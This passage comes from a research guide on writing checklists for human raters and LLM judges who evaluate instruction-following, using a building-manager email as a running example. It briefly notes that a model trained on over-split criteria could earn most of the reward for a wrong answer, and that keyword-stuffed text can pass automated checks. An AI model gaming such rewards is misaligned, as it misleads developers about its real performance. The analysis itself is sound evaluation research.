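8. no mention of the cost
9. weekdays only, if the email gives the caretaker's number

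The sentence about the pump isn't on the list because it only gives information. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, also excludes background information from its definition of a constraint. But the rater needs these facts to check the second demand, so the writer should copy them into the criterion. If the criterion is "Does the first paragraph give the correct date and times?", the rater has to reread the instruction or rely on her memory of it. She can check the response without doing either if the criterion is "Does the first paragraph say that the water will be off on Tuesday 11 May from 9 am to noon?"

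For LLM judges, at least, the right answer seems to be the most useful part of a grading guide. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. Without that answer, every judge's scores drifted. Automatic checklist generators often leave out the answer. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that, on financial questions, most of them named the experts' criteria but not the expected values. The paper's own system did better, but matched only 41 to 81 per cent of the experts' criteria together with their values, depending on the benchmark.

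Next, the writer splits demands that combine several requirements. An email can be polite but full of jargon, and a rater who sees that it is polite may tick the seventh item without checking for jargon. The second demand combines a date, two times and a reason. The reason can be a separate item, but this writer keeps the date and times together because a resident needs both to know when the water will be off.

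### If there are no bullets, how long are they?

The checklist's writer has to decide in advance whether a response can meet a length limit on something it doesn't contain. This applies to an email without bullets, as it did to the age rating without an explanation.

Wen and colleagues settle it with their strict rule, under which a response that fails one question also fails every question that depends on it. In a Chain, every question about a task depends on the questions about the task before it. In a Selection, all the questions about a branch depend on whether the response took the right one. Constraints joined by And don't depend on one another. The judge answers each question separately, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and then

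final answer to a question = its own answer × the answers to all the questions it depends on

This penalises chained tasks heavily. In one of their examples, the model must give the year the *Mona Lisa* was painted, then describe the background, then summarise the painting's impact. A response with the wrong year would fail all three tasks, however good the rest was.

Even so, the rule brought scores slightly closer to people's opinions. Annotators compared 500 pairs of responses and could call a tie. Scores with the rule matched their judgments on 61.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 57.4 per cent without it, a difference of about 20 pairs. GPT-4 had answered most of the questions, so this isn't evidence that human raters would apply the rule well.

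The rule gives a sensible result for bullets in the water email. The manager wanted them, so an email without any fails both the criterion about bullets and the one about their length. But the checklist writer should make dependencies as narrow as possible. If everything about the list depended on its having exactly three items, an email with four excellent items would fail on format, length and usefulness as well as on the number of items.

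The manager didn't require the caretaker's number, so an email without it breaks no rule. Under the formula, though, that email would fail the criterion about weekdays. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, splits a conditional constraint into a yes/no question about the condition and a requirement that applies only if the answer is yes. Here, the rater first checks whether the email includes the number. If it doesn't, she marks the criterion "doesn't apply", and it isn't counted for that response.

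### What the manager didn't write

An email could meet all nine demands and still be useless, for example if its three bullets were "Read this email carefully", "Tell your neighbours" and "Make a note of the date". *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining checklists, looks for such gaps by producing a response that satisfies the current list and having a reviewer note what it still lacks. It then turns the valid gaps into new criteria. Here, a new criterion would be whether the advice helps people manage without water.

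The instructions in *Rubricon* exclude criteria for gaps that matter only to one particular response. If the sample email told residents to fill the bath but not how full, that would be a fault in that email, and the checklist should not require every email to mention baths. Mehta and colleagues use separate bonus criteria for additions that are welcome but not required, such as a warning that the water may look cloudy at first. Bonus criteria can raise a score but never lower it. They also use penalty-only criteria for misconceptions a response should avoid spreading.

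The writer then decides how to count words. "Under 150 words" means 149 at most, but raters also need to know whether the subject line counts and whether "555 0142" is one word or two. Having everyone use the same rule matters more than which rule the writer chooses. One option is to use the word processor's count from the greeting to the sender's name.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests anchoring vague words with concrete features, thresholds, examples or decision rules. For example, the checklist could define "polite" as greeting the residents and making requests instead of giving orders. Raters should agree more often with this definition, but it is narrower than what the manager meant, and a rude email might still pass.

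### Twelve criteria and a test for each

Mehta and colleagues test each criterion by changing a response so that the verdict should flip, then checking whether an LLM judge's verdict does. With human raters, someone other than the criterion's writer should give the verdicts, because the writer already knows what she meant. The changes below start from an email that meets all twelve criteria and includes the caretaker's number.

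| Criterion | Change that should flip the answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Is it an email to the residents of Elm Court? | Address it to the plumber |
| 2. Does the first paragraph say that the water will be off on Tuesday 11 May from 9 am to noon? | Change noon to 1 pm |
| 3. Does the first paragraph say that a plumber is replacing the pump? | Move this to the last paragraph |
| 4. Does the email list exactly three things to do beforehand? | Add a fourth |
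| 5. Are they bullet points? | Run them together in a sentence |
| 6. Does every bullet have at most 12 words? | Lengthen the last one to 13 |
| 7. Does the email have at most 149 words, from the greeting to the sender's name? | Lengthen it to 150 |
| 8. Does it greet the residents and make requests instead of giving orders? | Replace "Please fill" with "You must fill" |
| 9. Is it free of technical terms that most residents wouldn't know? | Add that the plumber will "isolate the riser" |
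| 10. Does it avoid mentioning the cost? | Add the plumber's fee |
| 11. If it gives the caretaker's number, does it say that he only answers on weekdays? | Delete "on weekdays" |
| 12. Would each item on the list help a resident manage without water? | Replace one with "Make a note of the date" |

Each change should flip one answer, plus any that depend on it. If any other answer changes, the two criteria probably overlap. Criterion 11 needs a second test. The writer deletes the number, and the answer should become "doesn't apply".

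Borderline changes are the most informative. Suppose the writer adds "at no cost to residents" instead of the plumber's fee. Some raters will say that this mentions the cost, and others will say that it doesn't, because the email still gives no price. The writer could ask the manager what the instruction meant, or guess and reword the criterion as "Does it avoid any reference to money?"

Mehta and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in a criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration". An LLM judge could fail a poem for the words "his heart". They changed the wording to "poetic alliteration (repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds)", which excludes "his heart" because "his" is normally unstressed.

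### How finely should criteria be split?

Most guides tell the writer to put only one requirement in each criterion. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of checklist-guided judging, requires "exactly one constraint" per criterion so that raters can verify each separately. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* treats bundled criteria as a defect because they prevent consistent partial credit.

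Mehta and colleagues object that splitting can go too far. For example, if a request asks for the notes of a C7 chord, which are C, E, G and B flat, a checklist with one criterion per note would give 75 per cent to a response that lists C, E, G and B, although those notes make a different chord. A model trained on such scores would earn most of the reward for a wrong answer. They recommend "maximum viable atomicity", which means splitting down to the smallest unit that is still meaningful. By that standard, the date and times in the water email belong together, because a resident who has the right day and the wrong hours will still be caught without water.

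The authors work for Surge AI, a company that sells data written and labelled by people, so they have a commercial interest in showing that expert checklists are worth paying for, but no obvious reason to favour larger criteria. A bigger weakness is that they didn't compare fine and coarse versions of the same checklists or establish which of their design decisions made a difference.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since "exactly one constraint" doesn't specify whether a chord counts as one constraint or four. How much the choice matters also depends on how the response is scored. A wrong note fails the response either way if it has to meet every criterion to pass, but if the score is the share of criteria met, splitting the chord changes how much it counts. A developer could have raters check the four notes separately but award one point only if all four are right. The raters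 would give more answers, but the developer would know which note was wrong.

How finely to split an instruction may also depend on who judges the response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that finer criteria are fully useful only when the judge can apply them reliably. It describes a case in which a small LLM judge needed more precise criteria than larger ones, which tolerated vague wording. New human raters may similarly need more detail than experienced ones, but this evidence is only about models.

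### Careful raters with a bad checklist

Zhang and colleagues had two people with experience in evaluating language models choose the better response in each of 100 pairs, using checklists written by human experts and checklists written by Google's Gemini. The experts wrote their criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing the responses. The raters picked the right response 92 per cent of the time with the experts' checklists and 61 per cent with Gemini's, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When Gemini judged the responses, it was right 83 per cent of the time with the experts' checklists and 54 per cent with its own.

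In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written checklist rewards a response that asks for the rate. The model-written checklist tests whether the arithmetic is right for whatever rate the response assumes. A rater who applies the model-written checklist conscientiously will prefer a response that invents a rate of 3 per cent to one that asks for the rate. Reading more carefully won't help her, and a careless rater who ignored the checklist might judge better.

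A missing criterion is harder to notice. Without criterion 12, three raters could check the email with the useless bullets, answer every question correctly and agree perfectly. Some guidelines forbid raters to go beyond the list. *IF-CRITIC* (2025), a project on automated judging, tells annotators to focus exclusively on the listed constraints, though it also tells them to interpret each in the context of the whole instruction. Restricting raters to the list makes their answers comparable, but it also means that nobody will report a criterion that the checklist's writer forgot.

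The drop to 61 per cent probably overstates the problem for ordinary responses. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The raters also chose between two responses, which is a different task from finding every violation in one. They always had a checklist, so the study can't show whether Gemini's checklists were worse for people than none, or whether the human-written ones helped. LLM judges were also tested without a checklist. On the full set of 1,147 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash was right 56 per cent of the time with no checklist, 58 per cent with its own and 85 per cent with a human-written one.

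Generated checklists tend to be incomplete and padded. The five methods that Zhang and colleagues tested recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the human-written criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched no human-written one. The matching was strict, so some of the unmatched criteria may have been reasonable. Human-written lists have faults too. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a pair of responses from the same benchmark in which the better story lost because the verdict depended on whether a response named a particular breakfast item.

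Training can reduce these errors. In *C2* (2026), the researchers examined 80 checklists from a small model and 80 from a trained version of it, without knowing which was which. The share with irrelevant criteria fell from 26 to 12.5 per cent, and the share missing a key constraint fell from 21 to 10 per cent, which is still high if nobody reviews the checklists.

Newer and larger models haven't removed the problem either. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) used 105 health questions that already had expert-written checklists. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question, then edited its answer until it met every criterion on a model-written checklist. If that checklist covered what the experts cared about, the edits should also have raised the answer's score on the experts' checklist. Scores didn't improve with checklists from Qwen3.8-27B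 and improved only a little with those from Claude Opus 5. Editing answers to fail a model-written checklist had a much larger effect, substantially lowering their scores on the experts' checklists. An LLM judge did all the scoring. These results suggest that a model-written checklist can help a developer detect when responses have become worse, but a response that meets every criterion on it may still lack much of what an expert would require.

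### Criteria that change once people see responses

Experts in Zhang and colleagues' project wrote their criteria without seeing any responses, so that they couldn't favour one. Mehta and colleagues have writers read several responses first and put the user's intention into their own words. Reading the responses first may lead writers to tailor the list to them, but without doing so writers may not think of the ways responses can go wrong.

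Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners write criteria and grade outputs. Most worked on a task in which a model picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but wanted to relax this to most entities after seeing how often the outputs broke the rule. The researchers call this criteria drift.

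When participants in the study graded each output as simply good or bad, three of the nine found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind and wanted the tool to take them through the criteria one at a time.

Whether drift is a problem depends on whose criteria they are. These practitioners could settle for "most" because they were deciding what they wanted from their own system, but a rater checking the water email has to apply the manager's criteria. If the manager wants at most 12 words per bullet, then 13 is a violation, however often models write 13. If the rater quietly relaxes the rule, the model's score will go up even though the model hasn't improved. Changing the checklist in response to a new kind of failure is different, because the failure can reveal an implicit constraint that the writer had overlooked.

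Drift also makes early and late verdicts inconsistent. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, and several went back to change theirs. It would be safer to read a sample of responses, revise the list, and then rate every response, including the sample, with the final version. The writer should also record any later changes so that nobody compares scores from different versions.

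### Revising a checklist after disagreements

Disagreements can show which criteria need revision. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this with a checklist of 21 yes/no items for judging how well research articles report their methods. Five LLMs applied the checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that experts had already rated, and the researchers then looked at the items on which models and experts disagreed most. The task is related to rating AI responses, but the articles were written by human scientists.

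Many of these items did not clearly distinguish partial from complete reporting. One required the number of cases in each group for every statistical model tested. The LLMs often answered yes after finding the numbers for only some of the models, where the experts had answered no. The revised checklist has one item about the final model and another about all the models tested. The researchers also split double questions in two, replaced vague terms with things a reader could observe, and removed "if–then" follow-ups.

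Agreement among the five LLMs and the human ratings rose from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 to 0.60. On two new sets of studies, about education and delinquency, it was 0.60 and 0.61. But some of the gain came from deleting hard items, including one on which models and experts had agreed only about 10 per cent of the time. For the original 38 studies, the researchers also converted the old human answers to fit the new items instead of having people rate the studies again. The five LLMs and the human ratings form 15 pairs, ten of which are pairs of LLMs, so this kappa mostly measures whether models agree with each other. Each LLM's agreement with the human ratings also rose, from a range of 0.31 to 0.52 across the models to a range of 0.42 to 0.73. It is unknown whether two people would agree more often with the new version.

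The human ratings were probably essential. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a similar procedure without them, in which an editing model rewrote the clauses that five LLM judges disagreed on. Afterwards the judges agreed more often with one another, but no more often with people. A developer who wants a checklist to capture what people meant therefore needs to revise it using some human answers. For the water email, the manager's answers would be the most useful.

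## Do checklists make raters more accurate?

Even a carefully written checklist may not help the people who use it. A direct test would have two groups of raters judge the same AI responses, one with a checklist and one without, and score both against independently produced answers. Nobody appears to have run this test. Zhang and colleagues compared good checklists with bad ones, but all their raters had a checklist. In the most similar experiments, people judged lectures, job applicants, medical manuscripts or computer code, and several measured only whether raters agreed with one another.

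### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose two raters judge 100 responses, 20 of which contain a serious factual error. They judge each response as a whole and pass all 80 sound ones. Each notices 60 per cent of the errors, independently of the other. On average, both notice the error in 36 per cent of the faulty responses and both miss it in 16 per cent, so they give the same verdict on 52 per cent of them. Over all 100 responses, they agree on about 90, and each rater judges about 92 correctly.

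Suppose raters check 100 responses using a checklist that asks about format and length but not facts, and they answer only what it asks. If the format and length are fine in every response, the raters pass all 100. They agree on every response but are right about only 80, because the other 20 contain factual errors.

A checklist that asked about the facts might raise both agreement and accuracy. If each rater then noticed 90 per cent of the errors, they would agree on about 96 responses and each judge about 98 correctly. A researcher who knew only that agreement had risen couldn't tell which checklist the raters had used.

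### Three experts score each response twice

Qin and colleagues compared the two methods on AI responses, but measured only agreement. Three experts scored five models' responses to 50 instructions from 1 (very bad) to 5 (excellent), then answered the yes/no questions about each response. The researchers used each method to compare the models in pairs, allowing ties, which produced 500 comparisons per expert and method.

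| Fleiss' kappa among the three experts | Easy set | Hard set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Share of criteria met | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The experts agreed with one another far more often when they answered the questions than when they gave scores. If checklists helped mainly by making many constraints easier to handle, agreement should have risen more on the hard set, where instructions have more than twice as many constraints. But kappa rose by 0.30 on the easy set and by 0.19 on the hard one, although Qin and colleagues write that the advantage was clearest on the hard set. With only 25 instructions in each set, the difference between those gains could be due to chance.

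The experts always gave the overall score first, so that answering the questions couldn't influence it. By the time they answered the questions, they had already read and judged the response, so some of the extra agreement may come from the second look. Reversing the order for half the responses would have shown how much.

The two methods also require different judgments. A response can omit minor details and still score a 4, but one that lacks critical details gets a 3. Two experts may both notice that a recipe leaves out the oven temperature and still disagree about whether that is critical. With yes/no questions they don't have to decide, because every criterion counts the same. This may be part of the reason they agree more. Equal weighting is an advantage if it suits the user, but it can mislead if the oven temperature matters more than, say, a missing title.

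The overall score also covers accuracy, while the questions mainly cover what the instruction states. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess truthfulness. A checklist that omits factual errors, like the one in the invented example, is therefore quite realistic.

### Rating the parts instead of the whole

Psychologists have compared overall ratings with separate ratings of several qualities for decades, but the US National Institutes of Health declined to use separate ratings for grant proposals because nobody had tried them on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, therefore had people rate convention talks either overall or on each of five criteria. Raters who used the five criteria agreed more closely with one another in four of the six sessions, and the difference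 was statistically significant in three of those. In a second experiment, with posters, they again agreed more closely, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of this gain is simple arithmetic. An average of five ratings is less noisy than a single one, for the same reason that five measurements are better than one. If r is the correlation between two raters' scores on a single criterion, the correlation between their averages over k criteria is

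r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3 and five criteria, the formula gives a correlation of 0.68. It assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality and that a rater's errors on them are independent. But a rater who likes a speaker may score that speaker higher on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. If half the noise in each rater's scores came from such general likes and dislikes, the correlation would be only 0.42. So separate ratings help most when raters judge each criterion on its own.

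*Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (1990) reports an experiment in which people rated videotaped lectures at three levels of detail. Both agreement and accuracy improved when they judged more specific aspects. Asking them to estimate how often the lecturer did various things, instead of rating him on a scale, did not help. This is some of the better evidence for checklists, although a lecturer's performance is a matter of degree, while most constraints on an AI response are either met or not.

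People don't necessarily like rating each item separately. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), participants evaluated colleges in two studies and job applicants in a third. They preferred to give overall ratings in all three, even though the separate ratings did better statistically. One of the statistical measures was nearly circular, because it tested how closely the ratings followed the four facts supplied about each college, and the separate ratings were ratings of those same facts. A fairer measure was whether the ratings matched the participants' own choices between pairs of colleges. On that measure, the separate ratings did better when people evaluated 10 colleges, but not when they evaluated 60. If the same is true of AI responses, a short trial could overstate how much a checklist helps someone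 who rates dozens of responses a day.

The study of job applicants tested whether people like overall ratings because they can factor in considerations that appeal to them but shouldn't count. The results suggested that people generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant facts when they gave separate ratings. A rater who gives an AI response a single score can likewise reward a friendly tone that nobody asked for. A checklist that doesn't mention tone gives her nowhere to record it, though the tone may still make her more lenient on the other criteria.

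Splitting a task can also reduce simple mistakes. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) had 110 people add up receipts, sort lines of numbers or transcribe recordings. Everyone did their task both as a whole and in small steps. With a ten-item receipt, for example, they entered the total in one version and added one item at a time to a running total in the other. People made fewer errors in small steps on all three tasks. The estimated share of wrong receipt totals fell from about 10 to about 5 per cent. The small steps took longer overall, but 77 per cent of people preferred them, unlike the people who rated colleges.

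Cheng and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results reduced the work people had to do in their heads. A checklist may similarly help a rater by recording which constraints she has already checked. They also suspect that small steps would not help someone sort only three lines, because she could keep those in mind. That would make checklists more useful for long instructions than for short ones, but the experts' kappas show the opposite.

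### Novices with a checklist and reviewers without one

Peer review of medical research offers a test. Reports of clinical trials are supposed to state certain things, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and what harms occurred. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed such a report. After online training with feedback, each checked one manuscript against a checklist that covered eight areas of reporting and whether the trial's main outcome had been changed since registration. Chauvin and colleagues compared these answers with the journ

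 reviewers' comments on the same manuscripts, using gold labels from pairs of experts.

| | Novices with the checklist | Journals' reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete areas caught | 86% | 20% |
| Complete areas wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Changed outcomes caught | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

The novices classified an average of 6.4 of the nine items per manuscript correctly, and the journals' reviewers 5.0. The difference looks modest because the novices raised many more false alarms. On the eight areas of reporting, d′, which measures the ability to detect a problem separately from the willingness to report one, was about 1.4 for the novices and −0.1 for the reviewers. The reviewers were no more likely to comment on an incomplete area than on one that was fine. On changed outcomes, d′ was about 1.0 for the novices and 0.8 for the reviewers, so the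 checklist seems mainly to have made people more willing to report a problem there. The d′ values are rough because they pool different manuscripts and areas.

The comparison was hardly fair to the journals' reviewers, who had not been asked about any of these items. They were giving a general opinion of the research and may not have thought a small gap in the reporting worth mentioning. The novices also had training and nothing else to check. The experiment therefore shows that people catch far more when they are asked specific questions than when they are not. A checklist should add less for a rater who judges a whole response, because she normally has the user's instruction to tell her what to look for.

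The novices' false alarms were partly due to the checklist's design. It divided each area into several points, and an area counted as incomplete if even one was missing. The experts were told to flag only gaps that would be a real obstacle to someone reviewing the evidence, so a novice could follow the checklist perfectly and still disagree with the gold label. If novices wrongly flag 39 per cent of complete areas and their errors are independent, only about 2 per cent of manuscripts that are complete in all eight areas would pass. A developer who turns every detail of an instruction into a criterion could make raters equally strict, however careful they are.

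### A list that nobody has to fill in

A checklist can also serve just as a reminder. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested this in two randomised trials with medical journals. In one, reviewers of half the manuscripts received an extra email listing ten important items that authors often report badly, with a request to check them and ask for anything missing. The other did the same for trial plans, with a different list of ten.

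The emails made little or no difference. In the published trial reports, 69.3 per cent of the ten items were adequately reported when reviewers had received the email and 66.6 per cent when they hadn't. For the trial plans, the figures were 46.1 and 45.6 per cent. The confidence intervals include gains of up to eight percentage points for the reports and six for the plans, both far smaller than the difference between the novices and the journals' reviewers.

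However, Speich and colleagues measured the published articles, not what reviewers noticed. For the email to have an effect, a reviewer had to read it, check the manuscript, find the gap and mention it, and the authors had to fix it. A failure at any step would have produced the same result. The researchers suggest that reviewers, who are unpaid and already busy, may not have wanted another task. They also point out reviewers may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do.

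Giving someone else the job of checking seems to work better. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomly assigned 24 manuscripts to the usual process or to an additional check by a researcher who knew the reporting guideline well. Speich and colleagues say that this trial and an earlier one found a strong improvement. The items were similar to those in the emails, but someone was assigned to check them and follow up. For AI responses, showing raters a list of constraints beside a box for an overall score may likewise do little, while requiring an answer on each constraint may do much more.

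An experiment with 67 professional Java developers suggests that even requiring people to answer every checklist item doesn't guarantee careful checking. The developers looked for bugs in one small and two large changes to a program. One group had no aid, and another had a checklist of 18 items, with at least one relevant to each bug. A third group had a guided version of the checklist that took them through the code piece by piece and made them mark each item before they could continue. All three groups did poorly. On average, developers found 12.5 per cent of the bugs in the small change and 7.5 and 2.4 per cent in the two large ones.

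Of 12 comparisons between an aid and no aid (two aids, three changes, and two measures, the share of bugs found and the number found per minute), three favoured an aid at a lenient significance threshold, where chance alone would produce about one difference. The guided checklist seemed to help with the small change, and the ordinary checklist with the harder of the two large ones. The guided checklist also added half an hour on average.

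Most of these developers rarely reviewed code, and on the large changes they answered fewer than half of the comprehension questions correctly. A prompt to check for a particular kind of bug does little to help someone who doesn't understand the code, and the guided version could only ensure that reviewers ticked the items. A rater without tax knowledge would have the same difficulty with a criterion about Anna's condo that left out the deadline.

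The experiment also measured cognitive load by asking the developers how difficult they found each review and how much effort they made. Those with the ordinary checklist reported a lower load on the hardest change. But on the small change, and to some extent on one of the large ones, developers who reported a higher load found more bugs, perhaps because they were trying harder. If so, a checklist that makes rating feel easier doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, and asking raters which checklist is less tiring is a poor way to choose one.

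### When an overall rating does just as well

Medical schools have long debated whether checklists make examiners more accurate. In a practical examination, an examiner watches a student treat a simulated patient and either ticks off the required steps or rates the performance as a whole. According to *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, earlier research suggested that experts' overall ratings were better than checklists at measuring how competence grows.

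*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* supports this view. Examiners assessed 144 junior doctors with a checklist, a nine-item competency scale and an overall performance scale, and eight raters later reassessed videos of 22 of them. The researchers call the checklist the weakest link. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability between raters was 0.30 for whether checklist steps were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely, compared with 0.49 for the clinical part of the competency scale.

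The doctors had also taken a knowledge test, which is a useful outside measure. Their test scores correlated at 0.27 with the overall ratings and 0.14 with the checklist scores. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The test also measured knowledge rather than practical skill, so it can't show which method was more accurate.

Other examinations have produced different results. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, some pairs of raters used a yes/no checklist to assess simulated emergencies with children, and other pairs used a broader scale with a description for each level. Both methods had a reliability above 0.9. In the study of echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart), the checklist was more reliable than the overall rating, and both distinguished between levels of expertise among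 45 physicians. The researchers think the checklist may have done so well because raters scored each item on a five-point scale instead of marking yes or no.

Graded answers could help raters with a criterion such as "captures the key points", which a summary can meet to varying degrees. They seem less suitable for a word limit. They also give raters something new to disagree about. Pham and colleagues found that their freelancers disagreed about whether stories met constraints fully or only partially.

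Checklists may work badly in medicine because a doctor can complete every step without treating the patient well. An expert who reaches the right diagnosis after skipping half the questions can score lower than a student who asks them all in a confused order. A checklist can misjudge an essay's quality in the same way, but when a user gives explicit constraints, the task is to meet every item on the list. If the user asked for ten one-sentence reviews, a response with nine fails that constraint, however good an expert thinks it is overall. The medical results are therefore a better argument against using checklists to measure general quality than against using them to check constraints.

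### Checklists for LLM judges

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight LLM judges with and without checklists. GPT-4o was one of the judges and also wrote the checklists, using six methods. The judges chose the better of two responses in 885 pairs and gave scores from 1 to 5 to the 250 responses that experts had scored for InFoBench.

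When judges chose between two responses, six of the eight models did worst without a checklist. The researchers also tried using checklists selectively, asking each judge the same question ten times without a checklist and adding one only if its answers varied enough. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six kinds of checklist. It made no significant difference when the judges gave scores. No method of writing checklists was best in every case.

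The scoring test's gold label was weak because it was the rounded average of the three experts' overall scores, which agreed with a kappa of only 0.28. A checklist could make a judge better at finding broken constraints and still move its scores away from those of experts who cared more about something else.

Furuhashi and colleagues found signs of this when they removed criteria one at a time to see whether one judge's scores moved closer to the human ones. They inspected a sample of the criteria whose removal seemed to help and considered more than 85 per cent of them perfectly usable. Of those, 77 per cent overlapped with criteria that people had written. The researchers take this as a sign that human evaluation can be inconsistent. Another explanation is that a criterion can be correct but count for little in an expert's overall opinion. Most of the instructions also allowed many different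 good answers, and the researchers classed 43 of the 50 from InFoBench as open for this reason.

Human raters could easily use checklists selectively too. Two raters could each give a quick verdict and fill in a checklist only when they disagreed. This would save time on the easy cases, but it wouldn't catch violations that both raters had missed.

### What might explain the mixed results

Checklists probably help much more when people have to answer each item. The novices had to, and they caught most of the incomplete reporting, while reviewers who received a reminder by email could ignore it. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and the Java developers did poorly even when they had to mark every item. Requiring an answer can make a rater consider a constraint she would have forgotten, but she still needs the knowledge and time to judge it.

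Checklists also seem to work better when the items together make up the thing being judged. A receipt is the extreme case, because its total is just the sum of its items. Judging whether a response follows its explicit constraints is nearly as simple, but its helpfulness depends on many things that nobody listed. Ending the checklist with an open question, such as "Is anything else seriously wrong with this response?", can help. The rater could then report the useless bullets in the water email even if the checklist's writer had forgotten to ask about them.

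It can be hard to know in advance which parts to ask about. Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav (2022), in *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, studied people who had labelled three plot elements in sentences from news articles. The average kappa was 0.71. Much of the disagreement was about whether a sentence contained any plot element at all (kappa 0.70). When annotators agreed on that, kappa for the particular elements was 0.83. The higher figure leaves out the sentences on which they had already disagreed, so it doesn't mean that splitting the question made anyone more consistent. The comparison does show where clearer guidance would help most. Levi and colleagues preferred to split the judgments afterwards, partly because splitting them beforehand can build the researchers' preconceptions into the labels.

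Experts may need a checklist less because they already break the task down for themselves. Cheng and colleagues noticed that ordinary people did something similar when transcribing audio, pausing the recordings even when nobody had divided them into parts. Transcription was also the one task that didn't take significantly longer when split into small steps. But the journals' reviewers, who were more experienced than the novices, still overlooked most of the gaps. Expertise in a subject may not help raters much with a requirement they aren't thinking about.

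Checklists also have to be worth the extra time. The echocardiography researchers point out that overall ratings are quicker, so an examiner can assess more cases or a school can use more raters for the same effort. Suppose a checklist takes three times as long as a whole-response judgment and raises the share of faulty responses that a rater catches from 60 to 80 per cent. Three raters without a checklist would take the same total time, but if their errors were independent, their majority vote would catch only 65 per cent, so the checklist would be the better choice. If the checklist raised the share only to 63 per cent, the three raters would do better.

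An experiment on AI responses could separate several of these explanations by dividing raters into three groups. The first would see only the instruction and give an overall verdict, the second would also see a checklist but not have to fill it in, and the third would have to answer every item. All raters would name any violations they found, so nobody would get credit for failing a response for the wrong reason. If answering the items matters, the third group should catch more of the listed violations than the second. Some responses should also contain a serious fault that isn't on the checklist. If the third group misses those faults more often than the first, the checklist is drawing attention away from faults it leaves out.

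## Which checks can be given to code or to language models?

Some items on a checklist don't need a human rater. A program can count the words in the water email instantly and get the same answer every time, while a person has to count carefully or guess. LLM judges can do many of the checks that a program can't. Handing off these items shortens the rater's list, but this helps only if the program or judge is at least as accurate as the rater.

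### What a program can check exactly

The best-known set of code checks is IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has about 500 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as length, capital letters or output in JSON, a data format that programs can read. A newer benchmark, IFBench, has 58 types, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Both benchmarks measure the share of constraints a model meets and the share of prompts on which it meets all of them.

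IFEval scores each response strictly and loosely. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after the words "Sure, here is the answer:", which fails the strict check but passes the loose one. Which score is right depends on how the response is used. Someone reading it on screen will hardly notice the introduction, but a program that expects pure JSON will crash.

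A response can pass every code check and still be useless. If the user wants the word "refund" at least three times in a polite letter, "refund refund refund" passes the keyword check. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, handles the worst cases by giving zero to any response that is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive, however many explicit constraints it meets. This rule catches gibberish, but it wouldn't catch a fluent letter that refuses the refund the user wanted to offer. The IFEval paper also describes making its instructions more like real-world ones as a goal.

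Like raters, the program needs a rule for counting words. A common rule is to split the text at every space, which makes "555 0142" two words and "well-known" one. A dash with spaces around it also counts as a word, as does the # sign that marks a heading in some formats. A rater who ignores the dashes may disagree with the program about a 149-word email, even though both applied their own rules correctly.

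### The same eight words, asked for differently

Even with a fixed counting rule, the result of a test depends on how the constraint is worded. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short tasks, each requiring an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They changed only the wording of the constraint and checked every answer with the same program. Eleven models complied 49.5 per cent of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", but only 28.9 per cent of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

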